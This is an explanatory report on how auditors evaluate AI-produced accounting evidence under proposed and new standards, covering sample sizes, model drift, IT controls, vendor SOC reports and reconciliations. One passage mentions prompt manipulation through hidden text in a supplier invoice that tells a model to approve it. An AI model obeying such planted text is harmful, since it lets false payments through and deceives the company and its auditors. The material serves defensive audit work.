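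The proposal changes the definition of audit evidence. The current ISA 500 defines it as information the auditor uses to reach the conclusions that support the audit opinion. Under the proposal, information becomes audit evidence only after the auditor has applied audit procedures to it. The chain's lease table would not be evidence when the auditor received it, but it could become evidence once she had compared it with the contracts and the rent payments. Careful auditors already work this way, so the new definition would mainly make it harder to defend an audit file full of untested AI output.

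Auditors would also have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of all information they plan to use as evidence, whereas the current standard generally requires them only to consider it. This change probably matters less for AI output than for documents from outside the company, such as suppliers' invoices, because auditors already have to evaluate information the company produces. The proposed guidance also clarifies that company information includes data the company obtained elsewhere and processed in its own systems, which covers the lease table even though landlords signed the contracts.

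To support the evaluation, the auditor would have to test the controls over the information's reliability or perform other procedures. At the retail chain, a property manager might compare the lease table with the list of open shops every quarter. The auditor could test whether the manager does this and follows up on differences, or make the comparison herself.

The proposal includes five attributes of reliability. For the lease table, they could work out as follows:

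| Attribute | Question about the leases | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Do the rents and dates match the contracts? | Yes, in all 1,170 rows |
| Completeness | Does every lease have a row? | No, 30 are missing |
| Authenticity | Are the contracts genuine and unaltered? | Probably, but the auditor could ask the landlords about the largest ones |
| Absence of bias | Does the information lean one way? | Not for a rent printed in a contract, but it might if the model also predicted which leases the chain will renew |
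| Credibility | Is the source competent and trustworthy? | A signed contract is a good source for the rent, but a chatbot's answer is a poor one for the interest rate |

The AUASB summary stresses that auditors would use judgment to decide which attributes are significant for a particular test, rather than treat them as a checklist. An auditor looking for overstated rents might concentrate on accuracy, while one looking for unrecorded debts needs completeness. Under the proposal, auditors would still have to address both accuracy and completeness to the extent necessary when the information comes from the company, so they could not easily justify ignoring the missing leases.

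The IAASB chose principles over rules for particular technologies because technology changes quickly. That argument is strong for generative AI, since a standard that named the models of 2026 would be out of date by 2030. The disadvantage is that two competent auditors could apply the same principles to the same lease table differently, and one might test 25 contracts while the other compared all 1,200. The IAASB also decided against adding specific documentation requirements to ISA 500, so an inspector may find it hard to see why an auditor thought an attribute unimportant.

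New Zealand's standard setter, the XRB, also expects some extra work. Its *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026) lists the possible costs of getting more evidence about reliability and updating audit methods and training, which would be proportionately higher for smaller firms. These firms may also have the most trouble evaluating AI output because they have fewer technology specialists. Worked examples would help them more than further principles, and the PCAOB's staff has published some for a related rule.

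### Electronic information that passes through the company

Auditors receive much of their evidence from outside a company, such as bank data and supplier invoices, as copies provided by the company itself. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) explains that PCAOB standards did not specify what auditors had to do about such information when it was electronic. In June 2024 the PCAOB adopted paragraph .10A of AS 1105 to fill this gap. It applies to audits of fiscal years that begin on or after December 15, 2025, which means 2026 is the first year covered for companies that use the calendar year.

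Under paragraph .10A, the auditor has to understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. The auditor then has to either test the company's controls over those steps or test the information itself to see whether the company modified it and, if so, whether the change matters. The duty to understand processing covers anything a generative model does to the data, although the PCAOB did not write these amendments specifically for AI.

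The PCAOB's October 2025 staff guidance, *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company*, describes an auditor who tests whether a company's sales occurred. The auditor compares all the settled sales with the customers' payments. The payment data come from the bank through a daily automatic feed, but the company converts them into a format its accounting system can record. Because of this processing, the auditor concludes that the data need testing.

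The guidance gives the auditor two ways to establish that the payment data are reliable. One is to select some of the payments and confirm that they agree with the bank statements, whose reliability the auditor has already evaluated while auditing cash. The other is to test the controls over the feed, including the general IT controls, and confirm that they are effective.

The same test would be less conclusive if a generative model had also added information to the data. For example, when the model matches the pump customer's $47,200 payment, it might add a customer name and invoice number. The bank statement can confirm the amount and date, but not that the payment was for that invoice. If the model chose the wrong invoice, the auditor might accept a false sale as paid. She therefore has to test the added fields as information the company produced, perhaps by asking the customer which invoice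 it paid.

Audit firms found paragraph .10A hard to apply. In a July 2025 letter, the Center for Audit Quality (2025) told the PCAOB that oral discussions with the regulator's staff were not enough and that auditors needed guidance or changes to the rule to clarify it. In September the PCAOB (2025) issued a policy statement on how to apply the paragraph, and the staff examples followed in October.

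The policy statement gives auditors some relief from the testing requirement. In the staff guidance's example, a company has many small operating expenses from unrelated suppliers, who send PDF invoices that the company stores without processing or changing. The auditor assesses the risk as lower and concludes there is no more than a remote possibility that someone modified the invoices enough to make them unreliable. In such a case, the staff will not recommend treating the lack of separate testing as a violation.

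This is reasonable for thousands of small invoices, since a forged $300 invoice can't do much harm on its own. But if a company's AI tool converts each PDF into a standard layout and the company keeps only the new version, the company has processed the invoices, and the auditor can't use the same argument. The relief also depends on how likely the auditor thinks it is that someone changed a document, and that estimate should rise as documents become easier to change.

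### Forged documents and revised ISA 240

Forging a convincing invoice used to take a dishonest manager some skill, and forging 200 took a lot of work. Many forgers reused one template and left the same fonts or spacing on invoices that supposedly came from different suppliers. A generative model can give each fake supplier its own logo, layout and writing style. It can also take every date and amount from the ledger, so an auditor who compares the invoices with the ledger will find no discrepancies.

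The best early figures on AI-forged records come from employee expenses. AppZen, a company that sells software for checking expense claims, told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents it found that September, compared with none the year before. AppZen profits from concern about fake receipts, and its figure covers only the fakes its software caught. Padding expenses is also a different problem from managers deceiving an auditor. The figure therefore shows that people have begun to use AI to forge business records, but not how often auditors receive forged evidence.

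The older version of ISA 240, the international standard on fraud, allowed auditors to accept records and documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. The revised standard drops this permission. The IAASB's July 2025 fact sheet, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements*, explains that the board removed language that could undermine professional skepticism. The revised standard also requires auditors to stay alert to signs of fraud throughout the audit and not to favor evidence that supports management. New guidance warns that companies may use technology to commit fraud. The changes apply to periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, which means the 2027 accounts for most calendar-year companies.

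Another international standard, ISA 200, will still contain wording about accepting records as genuine. The proposals from August 2026 would remove it, but they are unlikely to take effect before 2029. Until they do, an auditor could cite this wording to justify accepting documents at face value. It would be a poor defense, because the revised ISA 240 deals with fraud specifically.

Auditors still don't have to authenticate every document. The proposed ISA 500 makes this explicit, and AS 1105 does not require US auditors to be experts in authentication. They have to do more work when conditions suggest that a document may be false or that someone may have altered its terms. But a good AI forgery may give no such sign, so the auditor has to look for conflicts with records the forger did not control, such as a delivery that the trucking company never made or a supplier with no tax registration.

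### Why a direct reply from a bank gains value

Suppose the pump manufacturer reports $4 million in a bank account, and the finance chief emails the auditor a PDF letter from the bank as proof. The letter's strength as evidence depends on how easily a company without the money could produce the same letter.

In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 companies report a false bank balance, and all the honest companies can supply a convincing letter supporting their balance. If only 20 of the dishonest companies can forge one, 20 of the 9,920 convincing letters are false, so the risk of a false balance falls from 1% to about 0.2% for a company with such a letter. If AI allows 95 of the 100 to produce a convincing letter, about 0.95% of the letters are false, and an auditor learns almost nothing from reading one. The effect would be similar with other rates.

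An external confirmation is a written reply that a third party sends directly to the auditor. To fake one, the finance chief has to intercept the request, impersonate the bank or find an accomplice there. If 2 of the 100 dishonest companies can do this, only 2 of 9,902 confirmed balances are false, or 0.02%. Generative AI makes it much easier to forge a letter, but it helps much less with getting a false reply into the bank's own confirmation system. Confirmations are no more reliable than before, but they are now much more reliable than letters supplied by the company.

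This advantage depends on the auditor controlling how the confirmation request is sent. The founder of Peregrine Financial Group, a US futures broker, forged bank statements for years with ordinary office software. He also told outsiders that a post office box he controlled was the bank's address, and answered their confirmation requests himself. The fraud collapsed in 2012, after the broker's regulator switched to electronic confirmations. More than $200 million of customers' money was missing. An auditor today who sends a request to an email address supplied by the company takes the same risk, and a forger can use AI to write the reply. The auditor should find the bank's contact details independently or use a confirmation service that has verified the bank.

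Auditors can also confirm things other than balances. ISA 500 mentions confirming the terms of an agreement, asking whether the parties have changed it, and checking that no side agreement affects revenue. At the retail chain, a landlord might reply that the lease now runs three years longer than the signed contract shows. The model would have missed the extension if nobody had uploaded the amendment.

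A confirmation covers only what the other party knows and checks. A customer can confirm that it owes $48,000 and still be unable to pay. A busy clerk may agree to whatever figure is on the form, and an AI agent that answers the customer's mail may do the same. The auditor can reduce this risk by leaving the amount blank so the customer has to look it up, but fewer customers then reply. If a customer doesn't reply, the auditor can check whether it paid after year-end, preferably using data she gets directly from the bank.

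## How controls are tested when the same input can give different outputs

An auditor cannot ask an outsider to confirm every entry an AI tool makes. When a tool handles thousands of small items, like the pump manufacturer's 2,000 journal entries a month, testing the control meant to keep them correct often takes less work than checking the entries themselves. Auditors can use a shortcut to test controls that a computer program carries out, but only if the program behaves the same way every time.

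### Why one test of a fixed program can be enough

The manufacturer's billing system blocks any invoice that lacks a matching order or shipping document. An auditor can learn more about what the system blocks by entering made-up invoices in a test copy than by checking 25 issued invoices, which all got past the block. She could enter four: one that matches, one without an order, one without a shipping document, and one for 12 pumps when the company shipped 10. If the system accepts the first and blocks the other three, she can often stop testing the block there.

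An auditor needs to test a fixed program only once per scenario because it treats identical cases identically. Testing a second invoice that has no purchase order, for example, would only repeat the first test. She can also read the program's rules to see which scenarios to test. If the rules never compare prices, she will see that without testing hundreds of invoices.

An auditor who tests a program in October still needs evidence that the same program ran in March. That evidence comes from general IT controls, which govern who can use and change a system and how the company approves changes. ISA 330, the international standard on responding to risks, says auditors may not need to test more items because computer processing is consistent. The PCAOB's standard for audits of internal control over financial reporting lets auditors carry over some test results from an earlier year if the program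 has not changed and the general IT controls still work.

If those controls fail, the auditor can't rely on the shortcut. Suppose a programmer can switch off the block without approval, and does so from December 28 to 30 to send out more invoices before year-end. The auditor's October test would still be correct, but it would not cover the invoices from those three days.

### Why a frozen model is still not a fixed program

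Now suppose the manufacturer uses a generative model to match payments to invoices, and management relies on its matches. The auditor gives the model the $47,200 "less freight" payment, and it picks the right invoice. If the model matches this payment correctly 95 times in 100, a single test usually won't reveal that it sometimes gets it wrong.

A company could reply that it has removed the variation. Many models pick each word at random from several likely ones, but a setting called temperature can make them always pick the most likely one. The company can also keep using the same version of the model. The tool would then seem to work like a fixed program, giving the same output whenever it gets the same input.

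The same input can produce different outputs on a vendor's servers. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The servers process many customers' requests together, and the order of addition can depend on how busy they are. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in the total can change which one the model chooses, and then the rest of its answer. A company that runs the model on its own computers can remove this variation with suitable software.

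The information the model uses can also change, even when the model is frozen. The matching tool looks up the customer's unpaid invoices, and that list changes every day. The same payment note could lead to a different match a week later because the customer has a new invoice.

Even if a language model always gave the same output for the same input, a larger problem would remain, because next month's payments will be new. An auditor can read a fixed rule and see that it treats all invoices without an order alike, but nobody can read a language model to check whether it treats "less freight", "net of shipping" and "delivery deducted" alike. A frozen model might always get the first phrase right and the second wrong.

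KPMG's *AI and automation in financial reporting* (2024), a guide for companies, distinguishes deterministic AI systems, which follow fixed rules and give predictable outputs, from probabilistic ones, whose outputs are uncertain. A frozen language model doesn't fit neatly into either category, because its answers may be repeatable even though nobody can state the rules behind them. The missing rules matter more to the auditor than the repeatability does. Freezing the model is still worthwhile, because she can then measure its error rate and apply it to later months.

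### How many items the auditor needs to test

Suppose the model matches a proportion *p* of payments wrongly, and the auditor checks *n* payments picked at random. Each has a chance of 1 − *p* of being right, so the chance that she finds no errors is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. She wants this chance to be at most 5% if the error rate is as high as the limit she has set:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

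n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 5%, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.0513 = 58.4, so she needs 59 payments. For 1%, she needs 299.

| Error rate the auditor wants to rule out | Items needed, with no errors found |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If an auditor finds no errors in 59 payments, she has 95% confidence that the tool's error rate is below 5%. This means a tool with an error rate of 5% or more would pass her test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this tool's error rate is below 5%, since that also depends on how common worse tools are.

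If she finds one error in 59 payments, she can only say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 7.8%. To support a limit of 5% while allowing for one error, she should have planned a sample of 93. She can't check 34 more payments after finding the error and pass the tool if they are all right. A tool with a 5% error rate would then have two chances to pass, and would do so about 7.5% of the time.

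These numbers are no stricter than the ones auditors already apply to people. If an auditor tests 25 items that a clerk has checked and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident only that the clerk's error rate is below about 11%. Auditors accept such loose limits partly because they usually have other evidence about the account. They have to test a generative tool the same way they test a clerk, without the special treatment they give fixed programs.

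Low error rates can still involve a lot of money. The manufacturer posts 24,000 entries a year averaging $8,000, or $192 million in total. If 1% are wrong by their full amount, the errors come to $1.92 million, almost twice the company's materiality of $1 million. To rule out errors above the $750,000 testing threshold, the auditor would need to show that the error rate is below 0.39%, which requires testing 766 items and finding no errors. These figures assume the worst case, because some errors cancel out and others, such as matching a payment to the wrong invoice of the right customer, don't change total receivables.

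### What the calculation assumes

The auditor has to choose the sample at random from everything the tool processed. If the controller chooses 59 payments with clear invoice numbers, the auditor learns nothing about the others. Even a random sample can contain too few of the difficult cases. Suppose 2% of payments come with an unusual note, and the model gets half of those wrong and all the others right. The overall error rate is then 1%, and a sample of 59 has a 55% chance of containing no errors. An auditor who suspects this problem should take a separate sample of payments with unusual notes.

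The auditor also has to know the right answer for each item. For a payment, she can usually get it from bank records, the invoice and the customer. If the person checking the answers misses half of the tool's mistakes, the chance that a tool with a 5% error rate passes the 59-item test rises from 5% to 22%. The company's own figures can also overstate the tool's accuracy. If staff rewrote the tool's instructions until it got a set of 300 old payments right, its score on those 300 will be better than its score on new ones. KPMG recommends keeping training and testing data separate to avoid this problem.

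The calculation also assumes that the system has not changed. Suppose the auditor tests 59 payments in June and finds no errors, and the vendor updates the model on September 1. If records show that nobody changed the tool before then, and the payments remained similar, her result is good evidence up to the end of August. It provides almost no evidence about the 8,000 entries the company posts from September to December, even if the new model is better.

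In January, she might instead take one sample of 59 from the whole year. About 20 of them would come from after the update. If she found no errors, she would have 95% confidence that the error rate for the year was below 5%, but even a 5% rate could result from no errors before September and a 15% rate afterward. The later months also matter more, because customers have 60 days to pay, so most of the receivables at December 31 come from sales in November and December, and because a US auditor's ICFR opinion is about the controls as they stood at year-end.

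A second sample of 59, taken only from entries after the update, solves this problem. The company can help by running the June payments through the new model before launch, since it already knows the right answers. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) recommends this kind of comparison with "known-good baselines". If the new model's answers differ from the old ones on six payments, staff need to check only those six. The rerun is less useful for kinds of payment that the company hadn't seen by June.

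### The general IT controls auditors look for

The auditor needs good general IT controls to know that there was only one update. According to TSCPA's *Considering Recent COSO Guidance*, an article from a state society of accountants, COSO deliberately left traditional general IT controls, such as network security, out of its 2026 guidance, though companies still need them. KPMG groups these controls into four areas: developing or buying a system, changing it, giving people access to it, and running it from day to day.

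The auditor can get a list of everyone who can change the matching tool or override its decisions, and check whether their jobs require that access. KPMG also recommends limiting the tool's own access. A matching tool has to read invoices and propose entries, but it doesn't need to change suppliers' bank details. In its 2026 paper, KPMG asks whether each AI agent has its own user ID. If agents share an ID, the ledger can't show which of them posted an entry.

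**Changes to prompts and thresholds.** A prompt is ordinary text, so staff may not think of editing it as changing a program. Suppose someone adds "ignore differences under $1,000" to the matching tool's prompt. If 100 customers a month each underpay by $800, the company misses $80,000 in underpayments a month, or $960,000 a year. Lowering the confidence level at which the tool posts entries automatically could do similar damage. KPMG recommends that companies review and approve new and changed prompts and periodically check that they still give appropriate results. An auditor testing this control should start from the system's record of changes rather than the approvals.

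Some vendors offer a model under a general name that always points to the newest version, so the model a company uses can change without the company changing any setting. The auditor can check whether the configuration specifies a version number. KPMG suggests that an accounting manager also review the vendor's statements about updates.

Deloitte recommends logging the model version, prompts, key inputs and outputs, and approvals. The auditor can then trace a past entry to the version and prompt that produced it. She also has to check that the log is complete. If the tool posted 24,000 entries to the ledger but the log contains 23,400, then 600 entries have no record. The people who configure the tool should not be able to edit the log.

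**Drift monitoring.** A model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, because the data change. For example, when the pump manufacturer begins selling in Mexico, it starts to get payment notes in Spanish. KPMG suggests setting performance levels that trigger a review, and Deloitte suggests tracking the volume and size of transactions and the percentage of outputs that people override. Suppose staff check 200 matches a month and normally correct four. If they correct 12 in October, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance, which would produce a count that high less than once in a thousand months. If overrides fall, the model may have improved, or staff may have stopped checking carefully.

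**Separation of duties.** The person who changes a prompt or threshold should not approve the change. KPMG also recommends keeping developers from putting their own changes into live use. In a small finance team, one analyst may write the prompt, set the threshold and sign off on the results, so the approval adds little. AI agents can create the same problem less visibly. KPMG warns in its 2026 paper that a workflow of several agents can combine roles that used to be separate, and that the risk is greater when the agents share a model, because one flaw can affect them all.

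AI can also take over some general IT controls. KPMG's 2024 guide lists authorizing changes and granting access among the tasks it could perform. If a generative model approves changes to the matching tool, the evidence that nobody made an unauthorized change depends on that model's error rate, so the auditor has to test that model too.

### Where KPMG and Deloitte differ

KPMG published its guide in November 2024 and still referred companies to it in its 2026 paper on agents. The guide recommends more automated controls for deterministic AI, because the outputs may be repeatable, and more human review for probabilistic AI. Deloitte's 2026 paper focuses more on what happens after a system goes live. It recommends moving from assurance at one point in time to continuous monitoring, and matching the level of human involvement to the risk of each use.

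KPMG and Deloitte differ mainly in emphasis, since KPMG also recommends monitoring and Deloitte also wants people to oversee outputs that could affect material amounts. The difference still affects the evidence an auditor is likely to find. She can examine the items that accountants reviewed at a company that follows KPMG's emphasis, but may find fewer reviewed items and more monthly figures on accuracy and overrides at one that follows Deloitte's. Those figures could help her extend a June result to August, but only after she has tested how the company produces them.

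KPMG's own examples don't always follow its division. In one, a software bot compares the bank balance with the ledger, and an accountant sees the reconciliation only if the difference exceeds a set threshold. KPMG treats this as an automated control supported by general IT controls, which makes sense for a fixed program. In another, a machine learning tool reviews royalty statements. It learns from past data and staff feedback which unusual amounts need investigation and which have a harmless explanation, such as seasonal sales. KPMG again lists an automated control, although this tool's rules are not fixed.

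Testing the royalty tool once per scenario would give the auditor only weak evidence that it works. She needs a sample of the unusual amounts the tool dismissed, because the accountants no longer look at them. She also needs to know when the tool learned from new feedback, since each round of feedback could change its decisions. In KPMG's more cautious example for generative AI, the model drafts a disclosure about property and equipment, one accountant independently verifies the draft, and the accounting manager then reviews it as before.

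Neither firm gives a sample size or an acceptable error rate for generative tools. Both papers are advice to companies, so the firms may have more specific instructions for their own auditors. *AI for ICFR*, from the smaller accounting firm Crowe, recommends that companies set in advance the conditions a tool must meet before anyone may rely on it. A maximum error rate would be an obvious condition. KPMG's *AI's transformative role in financial reporting* predicts a gradual shift from human review to more automated controls as confidence in the models grows. Measured error rates would be a better reason for that shift than confidence alone.

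### When a vendor supplies the AI

Many companies will get generative AI as a feature of accounting software they already use. The pump manufacturer's auditor can't normally inspect the software vendor's systems, and a vendor with 5,000 customers would not want 5,000 auditors to visit. The customers' auditors instead use a SOC 1 report from an auditor the vendor hires.

A SOC 1 report describes the vendor's system and the objectives of its controls, such as processing payments completely and accurately. A type 1 report covers whether the controls are well designed on a particular date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, and includes the tests and their results. An auditor who wants to rely on the vendor's controls for the year needs a type 2 report.

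The vendor's report may cover those objectives without covering the AI feature properly. The vendor's auditor might test who can change the software and whether the payment totals agree, but not how often the model chooses the right invoice. KPMG warns that standard SOC 1 reports may not address all the risks of AI agents, and that customers may be limited in how far they can rely on the vendor's controls to make AI output reliable. It advises companies to check whether the report has control objectives specific to the agents or covers the agents under broader ones. Even an error rate measured across all the vendor's customers might not apply to the pump manufacturer, whose own customers could write unusual payment notes.

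The report may also not cover the manufacturer's whole year. If it covers October 1 to September 30 and the manufacturer's year ends on December 31, it leaves out the last three months, in which the tool posts about 6,000 entries. Vendors often provide a letter saying that their controls haven't changed significantly since the report, but nobody has audited the letter, and a vendor might not consider a new model version a significant change. The auditor should ask for a list of model updates since September 30 and, if there were any, test entries from the last three months.

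The vendor's report also lists complementary user entity controls, which the vendor expects its customers to perform. For the matching tool, the manufacturer might have to choose the confidence threshold, limit who can change it and review the matches the tool is unsure about. If nobody at the manufacturer reviews those matches, a clean report on the vendor doesn't make up for the missing review. KPMG expects customers to rely more on such controls, performed by people, as vendors add AI to their products.

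The software vendor may get the model from a separate developer. The vendor's SOC 1 report can exclude the developer's controls, in which case the manufacturer may need a second report covering them. KPMG recommends getting one if the developer is significant. But the developer may have only a SOC 2 report, which covers security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. This can support some general IT controls, but it isn't designed around customers' financial statements.

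Bacudo reports that over the past year the AICPA issued guidance on how a vendor's use of AI may affect SOC 1 and SOC 2 work. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, a page for a training webcast on the AICPA updates, lists the main issues: when AI is relevant to customers' financial reporting, how the vendor describes it, who governs it, whether the audit team has the right skills, and how the vendor monitors data quality, reliability and bias. Relevance should be fairly easy to judge in many cases. For example, a vendor that uses AI to match customers' payments has more to explain to their auditors than one that uses it only to write marketing emails.

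In October 2026 the AICPA also proposed new SOC 2 criteria, which would add points on AI governance, model monitoring, training data, prompt manipulation and data poisoning, among others (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Prompt manipulation could involve a supplier's invoice with hidden text that tells the model to approve it. Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from. The AICPA is taking comments until January 15, 2027. The criteria would apply to work starting on or after December 31, 2027, with earlier use allowed. Because the criteria are for SOC 2, they would help customers' auditors only indirectly.

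The reliability of a SOC report also depends on the auditor who wrote it. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes concern about firms whose SOC 2 reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical for different vendors. In the same journal's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, accountants who do SOC work warn that technology companies' promises of faster, cheaper reports are damaging trust in the reports. If a report on an AI vendor contains the same tests as a report on an ordinary payroll company, the pump manufacturer's auditor has good reason to doubt that anyone tested the AI.

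Vendors may also offer an AI certification. In October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced one that they describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). A certification can help a company choose a vendor. But KPMG cautions that AI certifications generally don't directly address the risks that matter for ICFR, and an auditor still needs evidence about the entries in the ledger.

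### The proposal to let auditors test only controls

The IAASB's August 2026 proposals would remove the rule in ISA 330 that auditors must do some substantive work on every material account and disclosure. According to the AUASB, auditors could then rely on tests of controls alone if the inherent risk is not toward the higher end of the range, they have not classed the risk as significant, and the controls reduce it to an acceptably low level.

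After her tests, the auditor would also have to evaluate whether the evidence is sufficient for the risks she identified. The IAASB intends this step, along with stronger documentation, to balance the removal of the old minimum. The change would not apply to audits of US public companies, because the PCAOB requires substantive procedures for every significant account.

In the audit risk model, an auditor who does no direct testing has a detection risk of 100%, so audit risk equals inherent risk times control risk. With an inherent risk of 50% and a target audit risk of 5%, control risk can be no higher than 10%. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls miss a material error, not the tool's error rate, so it can be low even if the tool makes many trivial mistakes.

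The case for the proposal is fairly strong where AI handles many small, routine items. Suppose the pump manufacturer's tool records 40,000 small freight bills a year, and the company checks 2,995 of them against the original documents without finding an error. If the auditor confirms that these tests were sound and that the model didn't change, writing to 25 trucking companies would probably add little evidence. She could spend the time on the value of unsold pumps or on large sales just before year-end. Similarly, the IAASB wants auditors' work to follow from their risk assessment.

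The main danger is a mistaken risk assessment. Direct tests can catch an error in an account that the auditor wrongly considered low-risk. Without them, she has to notice it some other way. Auditors are more likely to misjudge risk with AI because its errors can be connected. A model that misreads a trucking company's new layout can repeat the mistake on thousands of freight bills, unlike a clerk who misreads a single bill. If 10,000 bills are each recorded $80 too low, the company's costs are understated by $800,000, even though each error looks trivial.

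Two other parts of the proposal need care where AI is involved. The IAASB would clarify that auditors may sometimes use evidence from an earlier period. This makes sense for a billing rule that hasn't changed in three years, but less for a model whose vendor updates it every few months. The proposal would also clarify that an indirect control (one that supports another control) can fail without affecting the auditor's conclusion about the control it supports. If the company was late in removing a former employee's access but the log shows that he never used it, the matching control may be unaffected. But if the company has no record of its model versions, the auditor can't tell which months her sample covers.

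The proposal's practical effect would depend on what auditors accept as a test of an AI control. To measure the matching tool's error rate, the auditor has to compare its answers with invoices and bank records. This is close to a direct test of the entries, and auditors already sometimes use one sample to test both a control and the entries. An auditor who checked only approvals, access lists and override rates could finish her work without looking at any freight bills. The final standard would be safer if it ruled out that approach for generative tools, or at least if its guidance included an example that did.

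## Why reconciliations that balance can still be wrong

Many companies count on reconciliations to catch an AI tool's mistakes. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) defines reconciliation as tying two sources together, identifying the differences, and explaining or correcting them. In a monthly bank reconciliation, an accountant or an AI agent matches payments in the ledger with payments on the bank statement. Some differences are harmless, such as a check that a supplier hasn't cashed yet. The reconciliation balances when no unexplained difference remains.

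### What agreement between two records proves

If every payment in the ledger matches the right entry on the bank statement and no entries are left over, the auditor has good evidence that the ledger contains all the payments from that account, at the right amounts. The bank keeps its records separately, so it is unlikely to make the same mistake as the company.

Agreement between two records is weaker evidence that they are correct if only the totals match. The ledger could omit a real $700 payment and include an invented $700 payment without changing the total. Agreement is also weaker evidence if the records share a source. If an AI agent posts a sale at the wrong amount to the list of customer balances, and the software copies that amount into the general ledger, the two records will agree even though both are wrong.

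Even a perfect match covers only the facts that appear in both records. A bank statement shows the amount, the date and usually the other party, which leaves several claims open:

| Claim | What can be wrong while the bank reconciliation balances |
|---|---|
| Classification | The agent records a repair as new equipment |
| Period | The company pays in January for a December repair, and the agent records the cost in January |
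| Customer | A customer pays $500, and the agent deducts it from another customer's balance |
| Existence | The company pays a false invoice for a repair that nobody did |

To test these claims, the auditor needs to get the missing facts from records or from people who know them. A plumber's invoice describes the work, and the job sheet gives its date. A customer can say which invoice it paid, and a building manager can say whether the plumber came.

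### Sixty repairs recorded as equipment

Suppose a building-maintenance company has a pretax profit of $8 million. Its auditor sets materiality at $400,000 and performance materiality at $300,000. An AI agent posts 3,000 expenses a month, averaging $500. One of them is a plumber's bill for replacing a worn valve:

| | Correct entry | The agent's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Debit | Repair expense $500 | Equipment $500 |
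| Credit | Bank $500 | Bank $500 |

Whether a payment is recorded as a repair or as equipment, the journal entry has equal debits and credits. The bank line is also the same, so the bank reconciliation can't show which classification is right. But a repair reduces this year's profit by its full cost, while the cost of equipment reduces profit gradually, through depreciation over the years of use.

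If the agent makes this mistake with 2% of the expenses, it misrecords 60 entries, or $30,000, each month. The total reaches $300,000 by the end of October and $360,000 by the end of December, but the bank reconciliation shows no difference in any month.

The effect on profit is slightly smaller, because the company depreciates the false equipment too. If it spreads the cost evenly over five years, it records about $36,000 of depreciation in the first year, and pretax profit is about $324,000 too high. That is still above performance materiality but below materiality, so this error alone would not normally make the statements materially wrong. But another $80,000 of errors in the same direction would bring the total to more than $400,000.

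If nobody notices the error, the company's equipment is overstated by about $576,000 by the end of the second year, even after depreciation. That is well above materiality on the balance sheet, although the error was too small to matter by itself in the first year.

### How an auditor can find the wrong entries

COSO's controls for automated posting include periodically redoing reconciliations by hand. This can reveal a false match between two payments, but it doesn't help in this case because a person who repeats the bank reconciliation gets the same zero difference as the agent.

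The auditor can compare entries with their invoices, but she has to sample from all 36,000 of the year's payments, because the missing repairs are not in the repair expense account. A sample of 25 has a 60% chance of containing none of the wrong entries, and she needs a sample of 149 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

It takes less work to examine the additions to equipment. Suppose the company really bought 40 machines during the year for $1.8 million, each costing more than $10,000. The list of additions then has 760 entries, 720 of them repairs. Three entries picked at random will almost certainly include a repair. But auditors often concentrate on large items, and an auditor who examines every addition above $10,000 covers 83% of the dollars and finds no errors.

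She can also search the whole list for patterns, such as small amounts, repeated suppliers or repeated wording. A company whose machines cost $45,000 on average has no obvious reason to buy 60 items at about $500 each every month. She might then find that invoices from the same plumbers were sometimes recorded as repair expense and sometimes as equipment, and that the agent recorded them as equipment whenever they contained the word "replacement". Searching for that word would give her a list of the other likely errors, which a random sample can't do. If the agent's mistakes had no common cause, this search would find fewer of them, and she would depend more on checking small amounts and on the sample.

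### The proposed limit on unexplained differences

The auditor could also find the missing repairs through an analytical procedure, in which she compares a recorded amount with the amount she would expect from other information. Suppose she expects expenses of $18 million for the year, based on the company's job sheets and price agreements, but the ledger shows $17.64 million. She investigates the $360,000 difference only if it is larger than she has decided to accept. If she accepts differences of up to 5%, or $900,000, she does not investigate it.

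ISA 520, the current international standard on analytical procedures, requires auditors to set the largest difference they will accept without investigating, but leaves the figure to their judgment. IAASB's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 520 (Revised)* (2026), part of the August package, would reportedly cap that difference at performance materiality. The maintenance company's auditor could then accept at most $300,000, so she would have to investigate.

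The limit makes sense because an auditor who accepts a larger difference may miss an error big enough to matter. It also requires her expectation to be precise. If her estimate of $18 million could easily be wrong by 3%, or $540,000, she can learn little from a difference of $360,000 and needs better data or a different test.

A cap would not help in every case. If she compares each of the ten branches separately, the average difference is only $36,000 and none may come near $300,000, so she also has to add up the differences. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out before she sees them. And if she bases next year's expectation on this year's ledger, the same 2% will be missing from both sides, and the comparison will show no difference. An expectation based on job sheets avoids this problem, provided the agent didn't prepare them.

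### What AI models did when a check would not balance

The maintenance company's agent makes the same mistake at a steady rate. In a test published in July 2025, real models did worse, because their errors accumulated and interfered with later work. Penrose, a New York team of AI researchers, built the test, AccountingBench, from a year of financial data from a real subscription software company with millions of dollars in revenue. The models had to close the company's books month by month, with a certified public accountant's work as the baseline.

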